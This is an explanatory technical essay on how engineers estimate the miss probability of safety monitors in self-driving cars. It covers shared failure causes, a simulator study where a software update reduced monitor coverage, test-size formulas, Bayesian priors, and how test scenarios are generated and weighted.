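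Even quite different systems can fail together if they depend on the same software to clean up sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby point out that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. They mention an October 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, which resulted from a poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack data (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). That software had no diverse backup.

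Maps are another possible shared cause of failure. In the Mobileye design, the car uses a detailed map to locate objects in a camera image in three dimensions. A lidar monitor may also use a map to ignore objects beyond the edge of the road. If both use the same map and it puts the edge in the wrong place, the primary system may place a pedestrian on the pavement, and the monitor may discard the lidar points that would have corrected the mistake.

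If the monitor has learned parts, as Zoox's does, gaps in training data can make it fail alongside the driving system. Two networks with different designs can both fail to recognise an overturned lorry if neither was trained on examples of one. Fog, heavy rain and low sun can affect several sensors at once. Ice can make the fallback manoeuvre fail even if both systems detect the danger.

Shared causes put a floor under the crash rate:

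crash rate = rate of shared failures + (rate of other demands × miss probability on those demands)

Suppose that a shared cause defeats both systems once every 10 million miles, and that other demands arise once every 100,000 miles. Improving the monitor then has less and less effect:

| Other demands that the monitor misses | Miles per serious crash |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1 million |
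| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 million |
| None | 10 million |

The budget in the worked example allowed one serious crash per 100 million miles, so crashes from this shared cause alone exceed it tenfold. No monitor exposed to the same cause can bring the crash rate below the floor. Engineers have to remove the cause or make it rarer, for example by giving the monitor its own sensors and power supply.

A seemingly small proportion of shared failures can put a high lower limit on the monitor's miss probability. In this example, they make up only about 1% of all demands. One assumption in the model of four highway-pilot designs discussed earlier was that one in eight failures of complex components had a shared cause. If one in eight of a primary system's failures also disabled its monitor, the miss probability would be at least 12.5%.

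### An update that made the car less safe

Even a correct measurement of the monitor's miss probability, made on real demands, would cover only one version of the driving software. Terrosi and colleagues tested whether it would still hold for later versions.

The researchers used CARLA, an open-source simulator of a city with traffic. A single neural network did all the driving. It learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the software receives a reward for good results. They saved the network at five stages of training, which gave them five versions of the primary system.

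The monitor had no learned parts and stayed the same throughout. It used two successive lidar scans to work out where objects were and how fast the car was approaching them, and it braked if the car was getting too close to stop in time. The driving network did not use lidar.

Each of the 150 trips started from a different place in the city and passed through 15 others chosen at random. Each trip was run at four levels of traffic with four random seeds, which vary the details of the simulation, for a total of 2,400 scenarios. Each version drove all of them without the monitor, and the paired replays described earlier showed which of its crashes the monitor would have prevented.

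The clearest comparison is between the second version and the fifth, which were the two best drivers when driving alone:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
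| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |
| Average | 0.60 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.154 → 0.174 |

The network's own driving improved at every level of traffic, with 31% fewer crashes on average. But with the monitor on, the car crashed more at every level, and 13% more on average. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with version 2 still applied to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the true figure of 0.174.

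With twice the usual number of vehicles, version 2 would have caused 69 crashes per 100 kilometres, and the monitor prevented about 52 of them. Version 5 would have caused only 51, but the monitor prevented about 31. The number of crashes it failed to prevent rose from 17 to 20.

Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to prevent a crash, and that the remaining crashes were harder for the monitor to prevent. This explains why coverage fell, but not why the car crashed more often, because an update that only removed failures could not cause more crashes. The increase suggests that version 5 also crashed in some new ways that the monitor could not prevent. Popov and Strigini had described this possibility twelve years earlier, with the example of a programmer who fixes a bug that the checker always caught but introduces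 one that it cannot catch. They argue that only changes that correct some failures without adding any are certain to make the whole system safer.

The fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance. The rise in crashes is less certain in some rows. There were 600 runs at each level of traffic, with at most one crash per run, so the 4% increase in the lightest traffic could easily be random variation. The evidence for a real increase comes from the results in heavier traffic and from crashes rising in all four rows.

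Training did make the car safer overall. In the lightest traffic with the monitor on, the first version crashed 0.228 times per kilometre, nearly twice as often as version 5. The monitor also made every version safer than it would have been alone, but the simulation guaranteed this by leaving out crashes that the monitor itself might cause.

Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to real cars. Their simulated car drove extremely badly but improved quickly, while a commercial system starts from a far lower crash rate. They also studied only one network and one course of training. They think the experiment shows that such reversals can happen, but not how common they are, so a safety argument cannot assume that they don't happen. They suggest repeating the experiment with better-trained networks. They also ask whether using the monitor's alarms to train the driving system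 would make the loss of coverage worse. It plausibly would, because the network would first learn to avoid the situations that the monitor already detects.

### Repairing the argument

Defenders of the multiplication argument can reply that different sensors fail for different reasons. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, whereas a camera has trouble with bad weather but not with those objects. They accept that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. But they expect a camera to miss objects in such weather and lidar to detect objects that aren't there ("ghosts"), because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. Their calculation treats misses and ghosts separately, so they argue that the sensors' errors are still likely to be approximately independent. Ghosts would also make the car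 slow down, which would make a needless emergency stop less dangerous.

This is a good reason to use different sensors, which reduce the overlap between the situations that are hard for each system (see the earlier table). But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no measured value for c. Fog also weakens lidar pulses, so lidar can miss objects. Some hazards are hard for every sensor, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van. Using different sensors does not keep the miss probability constant either. In the CARLA experiment, the monitor's coverage fell even though the monitor used a sensor that the driving network did not.

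Engineers could instead measure how strongly the failures depend on each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that this is necessary once independence can no longer be assumed, but hard. Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, measured how difficulty varied from input to input by analysing more than 6,000 programs written to one specification, but no carmaker has thousands of versions of its driving system to compare.

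Deliberately breaking the primary system would produce plenty of demands on the monitor. Popov and Strigini accept this method for some hardware faults. For example, exposing a computer to intense radiation should cause roughly the same mix of faults as cosmic rays do, only more often. But the design faults that engineers think of inserting may be nothing like the ones they have overlooked, so a monitor could catch nearly all of the inserted faults and few of the real ones.

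*Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* considers a safety system with one software channel and one hardware channel. It shows that engineers can make a cautious estimate of joint failures without knowing which demands cause the software to fail. They can calculate an upper limit from how often the software fails overall and how the difficulty of demands varies for the hardware.

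For a car, the equivalent would be to assume that every demand arises in the conditions where the monitor is weakest. The monitor in the day-and-night example misses 10% of hazards at night, so engineers would use 10% for all demands. At one demand per 100,000 miles, that gives a limit of one crash per million miles, far too high for the worked budget. They could lower the limit only by improving the monitor's performance at night. The limit can also be too low if the categories are too broad. If the monitor misses 50% of hazards on wet nights, an average for all nights will hide this, and the primary system may fail mostly on wet nights. Littlewood and Rushby later derive a different bound, which uses the probability that the monitor is perfect and does not assume independent failures.

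None of these methods makes an old coverage figure valid for new driving software. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the primary system and the monitor together every time the learned part changes, which they acknowledge takes much more work than assessing each part alone. This repeated assessment also brings back much of the burden that the multiplication argument was meant to remove. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had objected that with direct road testing, changing a single line of planning code would mean restarting a 30-billion-mile test.

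Their own method also relies on an assumption about updates. They would test the sensing system on recordings of human drivers, because they assume that any reasonable way of driving has only a minor effect on what the sensors encounter. This may hold for traffic in general, but it is less convincing for demands, which by definition arise from the primary system's particular mistakes.

Engineers can reduce the work of re-assessment by keeping a library of recorded situations and replaying them through each new version to check whether it fails where the old version succeeded. Finding no such failures is useful evidence, but it covers only the situations in the library. Using the same library to improve both the driving system and the monitor could also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for multiple versions of a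 program, where testing makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them.

The maker can also leave its estimated crash rate unchanged after an update until new evidence arrives. This assumes, as in the earlier example of a tenfold cut in demands, that the update removed only demands that the monitor would have caught. The estimate is still too optimistic if the update added new failures.

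To find out, engineers need demands from the new version, but a better driving system produces fewer of them. A fleet has to drive 100 million miles to meet 1,000 demands if they occur once per 100,000 miles, and a billion miles if they occur once per million.

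## How many tests a low miss rate takes

A thousand demands are too few to show that a monitor misses no more than 1 in 1,000. A monitor with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without a miss, so a clean record could easily be luck.

### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the highest miss probability that the budget allows, and n the number of demands in the test. If the demands are independent, a monitor with miss probability p prevents every crash with probability (1 − p)^n, and a worse monitor does so less often. Engineers who want confidence C choose n so that this probability is at most 1 − C:

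(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

They then take logarithms and divide by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3, and the denominator is close to −p when p is small. The number of tests needed is therefore roughly 3/p.

| Miss probability to rule out | Successes in a row, 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
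|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | **2,995** | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

The 50% column is there because carmakers sometimes use that level for vehicle components, as Kalra and Paddock note in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It is a weak standard for a monitor, because a monitor whose miss rate is just over the budget would still pass the test about half the time.

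"95% confidence" means that a monitor whose miss rate is over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that there is a 95% chance that the monitor is good enough.

A monitor that meets the requirement can still fail the test. One that misses 1 demand in 2,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a miss. To have a 95% chance of passing, a monitor would have to miss no more than about 1 in 58,000.

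For the formula to hold, engineers must also draw the demands at random from those the car will meet, leave the monitor unchanged throughout the test, and judge every outcome correctly. Thirty scenarios repeated 100 times each do not count as 3,000 independent demands, because a monitor that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so every time.

### After a miss

Kalra and Paddock also give the version of the formula for a test that includes failures. With one miss allowed, engineers need

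(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C

The first term is the chance of no misses, and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the number of tests n must be 2,995 with no misses, about 4,740 with one, about 6,290 with two, and about 10,510 with five.

Engineers have to decide in advance how many misses they will allow. Suppose they plan for 2,995 demands, see one miss, and extend the test to 4,740. A monitor exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

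These figures assume that the engineers leave the fault alone. In practice they will want to fix it and continue the count, but the earlier successes came from the old version of the monitor. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the software. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by it. The old record is still some evidence, but not enough for the engineers to resume at demand 2,996. Unless they can argue convincingly that the fix cannot affect other situations, they need another 2,995 successes.

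Repeatedly fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In another data set, from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

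### Counting demands or counting miles

The car in the worked budget encounters one demand per 100,000 miles, so it would have to drive about 300 million miles to encounter 2,995 of them. Its target is one serious crash per 100 million miles. By the same formula, showing directly that the car meets this target also takes 3 × 100 million = 300 million crash-free miles.

This is true however the target is divided between the primary system and the monitor:

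| Demand rate | Allowed miss probability | Demands needed at 95% | Miles needed to meet them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 million |
| One per 100,000 miles | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 million |
| One per million miles | 1 in 100 | 299 | 299 million |

If d is the demand rate per mile and m is the allowed miss probability, the test requires about 3/m demands, which arise over 3/(d × m) miles. Since d × m is the target crash rate, the distance is always three divided by that target. In both tests, the engineers wait for the same event, a crash that the monitor fails to prevent. Counting crashes is slightly easier because they don't have to work out which of the monitor's interventions were necessary.

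Splitting the claim therefore saves testing only if engineers can produce demands artificially. If each simulated demand lasts 30 seconds, 2,995 of them take 25 hours on one computer running in real time, while driving 300 million miles at 30 mph takes 10 million hours. The engineers still have to measure the demand rate on the road, but about 300,000 miles without a demand would show that it is no higher than one per 100,000 miles. With 95% confidence in each half of the claim, they have at least 90% confidence in both, with about a thousandth of the driving.

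In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli recognise this exception to their generally pessimistic conclusion. They consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion, and assume that each test input takes a tenth of a second. The expected test time is 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second in use, but only 16 days if it receives one a month. They set the monthly case aside because real-time systems usually handle many inputs a second.

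A car's monitor fits both descriptions. It makes ten decisions a second, but only demands count toward the miss probability, and they arise about once every 3,300 hours. False alarms can occur at any decision, so engineers have to count them in ordinary driving. This is practical, since 300,000 miles without a false alarm would show a rate of at most one per 100,000 miles.

Everything now rests on how well the artificial demands resemble real ones, whether they come from a simulator, a test track or recordings. Suppose that a share f of real demands are of kinds that the test leaves out. The test says nothing about those, so in the worst case the monitor misses them all:

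miss probability ≤ f + (1 − f) × (miss probability shown by the test)

If f is 1 in 2,000, it takes up half of the allowed miss rate of 1 in 1,000. Engineers then have to show a miss probability of 1 in 2,000 on the remaining demands, which takes 5,990 successes. If f is 1 in 100, no number of successes is enough, and engineers would need other evidence about the demands they left out.

### Why testing cannot reach the lowest rates

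Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. They treat the software as a black box, where the tester sees only whether each output is right, and they assume a constant chance of failure per input. For the ten-hour mission above, the average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

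Butler and Finelli also ask whether engineers could shorten the test by extrapolating from how a program improves as they fix it. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input had fallen from 98% with one bug removed to less than 0.1% with six removed. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures. If the trend continued far beyond the data, the program would meet the requirement once the engineers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. The same extrapolation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the other five programs in the experiment.

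Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result from different assumptions: failures arrive at a constant average rate, the testing resembles real use, and the observer knows nothing else about the system. Under these assumptions, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first see a billion failure-free hours. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but it has to be very strong. In one of their examples, an observer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must have more or less that much confidence in the system before the test starts.

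Kalra and Paddock apply the zero-failure formula to cars. They take the death rate with human drivers to be 1.09 per 100 million miles and assume that the self-driving car's rate is constant. Showing with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. Showing that it is 20% better, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, takes 11 billion miles, because the two rates are harder to tell apart. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same test takes 161 million miles.

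The amount of testing required depends on the target. The next table applies the zero-failure formula at 95% confidence to three of the earlier targets, assuming an average speed of 30 mph. The last column assumes a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter, roughly Waymo's current pace.

| Target | Events per hour | Event-free miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked budget, serious crashes | 3 in 10 million | 300 million | 1.5 years |
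| EU indicative figure, deaths | 1 in 10 million | 900 million | 4.5 years |
| Mobileye's 2017 proposal, deaths | 1 in a billion | 90 billion | 450 years |

The worked budget falls just outside Butler and Finelli's ultrareliable range. Mobileye's proposal is far inside that range, and road testing cannot show in any useful time that a system meets it.

### The miles that fleets have now

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at 25 mph. It would have taken 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now operates more than 4,000 robotaxis, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. It had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At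 that pace the total would have passed 300 million during the summer.

Those miles included serious crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Clubic writes that the fleet had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies that the fleet had about three. Three crashes in 271 million miles is one per 90 million, close to the target in the worked budget. But the formula that allows for failures supports a claim of only one per 35 million miles at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim of one per 100 million would take a total of about 775 million miles, with no further serious crashes.

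Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault, so not all of them are failures of its driving software. The record also describes the whole car, so it is little evidence about the monitor.

Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving cars before releasing them to the public. Waymo's record does not contradict this, since the company drove most of its driverless miles while running a public taxi service.

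Software updates are another difficulty. At 50 million miles a quarter, a 300-million-mile test takes a year and a half, and strictly speaking, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged throughout. It recalled its driving software at least twice in 2026, over problems with flooded roads and freeway roadworks.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, partly defend pooling miles across versions of the driving system. They suggest that if a monitor without learned parts makes the car much safer than the learned driving system alone, the car's crash rate might stay roughly constant while the driving system changes. They call this only a first approximation, because each new version changes the failures that the monitor has to handle. Such a change lowered the monitor's coverage in the CARLA experiment.

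### Starting from a partial belief

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything that engineers knew about the monitor before the test. A Bayesian assessor describes that knowledge with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the miss probability, and updates it with the test results.

A prior is a complete curve, giving the probability of every possible failure rate, and nobody knows enough to specify one fully. An engineer may have reason to be 80% sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but no reason to choose one curve over another that fits that belief. The choice would hardly matter if the data contained plenty of failures, but it can determine the answer when there are few or none.

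Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed, the assessor makes only two statements about the unknown failure probability:

- With probability θ, it is no higher than ε, the goal that the engineers were trying to reach.
- It is certainly no lower than some floor, since even a perfectly designed car can have a tyre burst.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. Zhao and colleagues prove that the one that leaves the least confidence after the test puts probability θ on a single value between the floor and the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ on a single value above the goal.

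When the test produces no failures, the two values are easy to find. The first is the goal itself, ε, because that is the good system most likely to have failed by now. The second is just above p, the limit that the engineers want to claim, because that is the bad system most likely to have survived the test. After n successes, the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is no higher than p is therefore at least

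θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

As n grows, (1 − p)^n shrinks faster than (1 − ε)^n, and the confidence approaches 1.

Zhao and colleagues use this method to revisit Kalra and Paddock's example. The claim is again that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and the engineers' goal was a car 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90% sure before any road testing that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure of the claim, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million, so the method increases the amount of testing for a sceptical assessor.

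The same formula works for a monitor. Suppose that the claim is a miss probability of at most 1 in 1,000 and the goal was 1 in 10,000:

| Belief before the test that the monitor meets the goal | Successes needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows how much the number of tests depends on the prior. An assessor who is already 95% sure that the monitor meets the stricter goal must be at least as sure that it meets the looser claim, and so needs no tests. The 830 successes in the row above only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%.

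The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however many tests succeed, because the assessor has given no reason to believe in anything better.

A single miss greatly increases the number of tests needed. After a miss, the most pessimistic prior puts the assessor's belief in a good monitor at the floor, where the monitor is almost perfect and would hardly ever have produced that miss. If the floor is one miss in a million demands, the assessor with a 90% prior needs about 7,660 demands after one miss instead of 830. The zero-failure formula's figure rises only from 2,995 to 4,740.

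### Where the prior comes from

One objection is that the assessor has replaced one unproven claim with another. Being 90% sure, before any testing, that a monitor misses no more than 1 demand in 10,000 is a strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear industry guideline under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

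The prior could come from the developer's track record. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify a 90% prior, a developer would need eight earlier monitors that all met the goal. Showing at 95% confidence that each of the eight missed no more than 1 in 10,000 would have taken 29,956 demands without a miss per monitor. The new monitor would also have to be similar to the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

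Zhao and colleagues reply that the prior can come from the design. A safety subsystem that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They acknowledge that justifying a prior strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars "remains an unsolved problem". They are more hopeful about looser requirements, and requiring a miss probability of 1 in 1,000 is far looser than setting a limit on deaths per mile.

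Even if the prior is debatable, the method makes fewer assumptions than choosing a standard curve for mathematical convenience. The disputed belief is a single number, θ, so a regulator who finds 90% too generous can put in 50% and see that the test needs 3,270 successes instead of 830.

For a monitor, though, that number has to cover more than the software. Verifying the software doesn't rule out demands in which the property the monitor checks gives no sign of danger, so the assessor also needs evidence that these make up no more than 1 demand in 10,000.

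## Where the test cases come from

Demands are too rare on the road to supply the several thousand needed for a test, so engineers produce most of them artificially. They can break the primary system on purpose, replay recorded drives, build scenarios in a simulator, search for conditions that lead to a crash, or stage dangerous encounters on a closed course. They can also run the monitor in real traffic without letting it intervene, and wait for demands to occur. Each method produces a different mix of demands and can make a monitor look better than it is.

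### Breaking the primary system

The quickest way to create a demand on the monitor is to make the driving software fail. The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) connects computing hardware to simulated driving scenes and corrupts the data passing between them. It delays sensor data, sometimes so much that the perception software loses the frame. It also shifts a sensor's recorded position and angle, as if the mounting had been knocked. Finally, it flips individual bits in a processor and lets the error spread through later calculations.

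*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) injects bad driving decisions directly, without recreating their cause. It records the commands that a learned driving system gives on a clear road, then replays them in a scene with an obstacle, so the car drives at the obstacle as though it were not there. This tests every safety design in the comparison against exactly the same fault.

Tests with replayed commands measure whether the monitor can stop the car when the primary system fails to respond to an object. But during a replay the car responds to nothing, not even a white lorry in daylight, which any decent monitor will detect. Real failures more often involve objects that are hard for both systems to detect, so using these tests partly means assuming that the two systems fail independently, which the tests ought to check.

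### Replaying recorded drives

A company can run new software on its fleet's old sensor recordings to see what the software would do. Zoox does this with a learned sampling method that favours rare and dangerous moments, according to the safety framework that CleanTechnica published. Waymo calls its version "simulated deployments". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty et al., 2022) reports that it has exposed previously unknown failures and situations that an older release handled but a newer one did not.

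Replay has real sensor noise and real traffic, but the traffic cannot react. If the new software brakes where the old software kept going, the recorded car behind drives straight through the test car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found that plain replay produced many collisions once the car left its recorded path, and that simulated road users trained to respond produced far fewer. Leaving the recorded path also means the car sees other vehicles from angles its sensors never recorded, so the simulator has to fill in the missing sides. *RECAST* (2026) tries to solve this by giving each vehicle a complete model.

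Some of these spurious crashes are easy for the monitor to handle, such as when a recorded car crosses in plain view without slowing, and they inflate its coverage. Braking cannot prevent others, such as being hit from behind, and these lower the coverage. A more lasting bias is that a fleet records only the roads and weather where the company already lets its cars drive. If engineers also used the recordings to tune the monitor, it will do better on them than on new ones.

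### Building scenarios, and searching for crashes

In a fully simulated scenario, engineers specify everything, including how fast a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and how far away the car is at that moment. They can run the scene with and without the monitor, as in the paired replays described earlier, so the test covers the whole chain from detection to braking.

In simulation, the model of human drivers matters as much as the model of the car. A pilot run in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) used a standard model of how one driver follows another and produced no collisions, because the model's drivers keep very large gaps. Collisions occurred only when the simulated drivers ranged from timid to aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) adds that both the mix of crash types and the way each crash develops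 must be realistic, including the other driver's last-moment attempt to avoid it.

One way to correct the mix is to calibrate it against crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) gives each kind of human error a probability, then scales those probabilities until the simulated crash types occur about as often as the real ones. The method assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. It can correct the mix of conflicts that human drivers start, but a monitor is needed when the primary system itself makes a mistake, and human crash records contain no information about those mistakes.

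Engineers can use an optimiser to find scenarios instead of choosing them by hand. The optimiser runs a scene, scores how close the car came to a crash, adjusts the speeds and distances, and repeats. Zoox uses this kind of search to find the conditions where a simulated collision is most likely, then generates finer variations of those conditions.

A search is good at exposing weaknesses, but its raw results don't measure the monitor's false-negative rate. An optimiser may return a thousand versions of one flaw in the primary system, and a monitor that handles that flaw will score a thousand successes. To find misses, engineers have to search with the monitor switched on, and even then the optimiser explores only the ranges they gave it. Kusano and colleagues also object that releases are hard to compare if the search picks different scenarios for each one.

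### Staging encounters on a closed course

Track tests use real sensors, brakes and tyres. Zoox uses closed courses for scenes that depend heavily on perception, which are hard to simulate accurately and rarely appear in its recordings. Waymo stages encounters at its own 113-acre site with real vehicles and people, using mannequins where real participants would be unsafe. Staff rehearse with only one participant moving at a time and mark the last point at which each vehicle can brake. Waymo records the sensor data and later changes the speeds or positions in simulation, which can make a safe encounter urgent.

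Staging tests is slow and leaves out many dangerous situations. Kusano and colleagues say that some high-speed scenarios are too risky to stage, and that the car can be allowed to hit only soft targets. A mannequin also looks much the same on every run, so fifty successful stops show only that the car's brakes work and that the monitor can recognise that mannequin.

### Running the monitor silently

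Engineers can also run the monitor in a car on public roads with its connection to the brakes removed, and record when it would have braked. This is the best way to count false alarms, because real clutter appears as often as it would in normal driving, and false alarms don't jolt the passengers.

Recorded driving is a weak test for false negatives. Situations that require the monitor to act are as rare in recordings as on the road, and while the car is still under development, a human driver usually takes over before the monitor would have needed to act. An alarm raised on a recording also does not show that the brakes would have stopped the car in time.

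### The what-if problem

On the road, a successful intervention is much harder to confirm than a miss, which is easy to recognise because there is a crash. Once the monitor brakes, nobody can see whether the car would otherwise have crashed, so every real intervention needs to be compared with a simulation in which the monitor did nothing.

Waymo faced the same problem with its test drivers, who often took control before anything had happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company worked out which of these takeovers had prevented a collision. Waymo first simulated what its software would have done without the takeover. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, a collision was possible but not certain, because the other person might have reacted. In one case, the software would have slowed sharply for a pedestrian. The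 vehicle behind had not slowed in the recording, because the test driver's takeover made that unnecessary, so its recorded path ran into the back of the simulated car. Waymo therefore had to simulate the following driver as well.

*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) applies a similar test to automatic emergency braking. It counts a predicted collision as true if the car would have crashed without slowing down. The researchers assume that the driver continues along the intended path at constant acceleration, as an inattentive driver would. That is reasonable for emergency braking, which is mainly meant to help such drivers. But a self-driving car's primary system might have braked by itself half a second later, in which case there was no demand on the monitor. To find out whether it would have, engineers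 should rerun the primary system's actual software from the moment of the intervention.

The choice of assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose a fleet encounters 10 real demands, and the monitor catches 9 of them but also brakes needlessly 90 times. The miss probability is 1 in 10. If analysts assume that the primary system would never have braked, they may class all 90 needless interventions as necessary. The monitor then appears to have caught 99 of 100 demands, so the same data give a miss probability of 1 in 100 and no false alarms.

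### Weighting the results

Artificial demands almost never have the same mix as real ones, and engineers often don't want them to. They test rare conditions heavily in order to see enough failures, then correct for this with importance weighting. Each test result counts in proportion to how common its condition is in reality, relative to how common it is in the test:

estimated miss probability = (1/n) × Σ w(x) m(x), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

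The sum runs over all n tests. For a test in condition x, m(x) is 1 if the monitor missed and 0 if it did not, p(x) is that condition's share of real demands, and q(x) is its share of the tests.

Suppose that engineers run 10,000 tests, half of them with a low sun in front of the car, and believe that low sun makes up 1% of real demands. Each low-sun test then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The monitor misses 400 of these demands and none of the others:

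estimate = 400 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.0008

The monitor's estimated false-negative rate is within the limit of 1 in 1,000. But if low sun actually makes up 3% of demands, the weight on low-sun cases is 0.06 and the estimate becomes 2.4 in 1,000. The monitor fails if the true share of low sun is above 1.25%.

More tests would not settle whether the monitor passes, because 400 misses already establish the miss rate in low sun to within about a tenth of its value. Engineers oversample low sun because a random sample of 10,000 real demands would have contained only about 100 in low sun and 8 misses. The uncertainty is in the estimate that 1% of demands occur in low sun, which has to come from road data. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats real-world exposure as an interval instead of a single figure. If the engineers can say only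 that low sun makes up between 1% and 3% of demands, they should report a miss probability between 0.0008 and 0.0024, and the monitor has not passed.

The absence of misses in the 5,000 ordinary tests is also limited evidence. A monitor that missed 1 in 5,000 ordinary demands would still have a 37% chance of completing those tests without a miss, and that miss rate would bring the total almost exactly to the limit. So even if the 1% is right, the estimate of 0.0008 does not give much confidence that the monitor meets the requirement.

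Weights cause the most trouble for conditions with few tests. Suppose that overturned lorries make up 0.5% of real demands, but only one of the 10,000 tests includes one. That test has a weight of 50. If the monitor misses, this result adds 0.005 to the estimate, five times the whole limit, and if it succeeds, overturned lorries add nothing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models fail, describes the same instability wherever a sampling method undersamples part of the failure region. A condition that never appears in the tests has no weight, and the formula does not show that it is missing.

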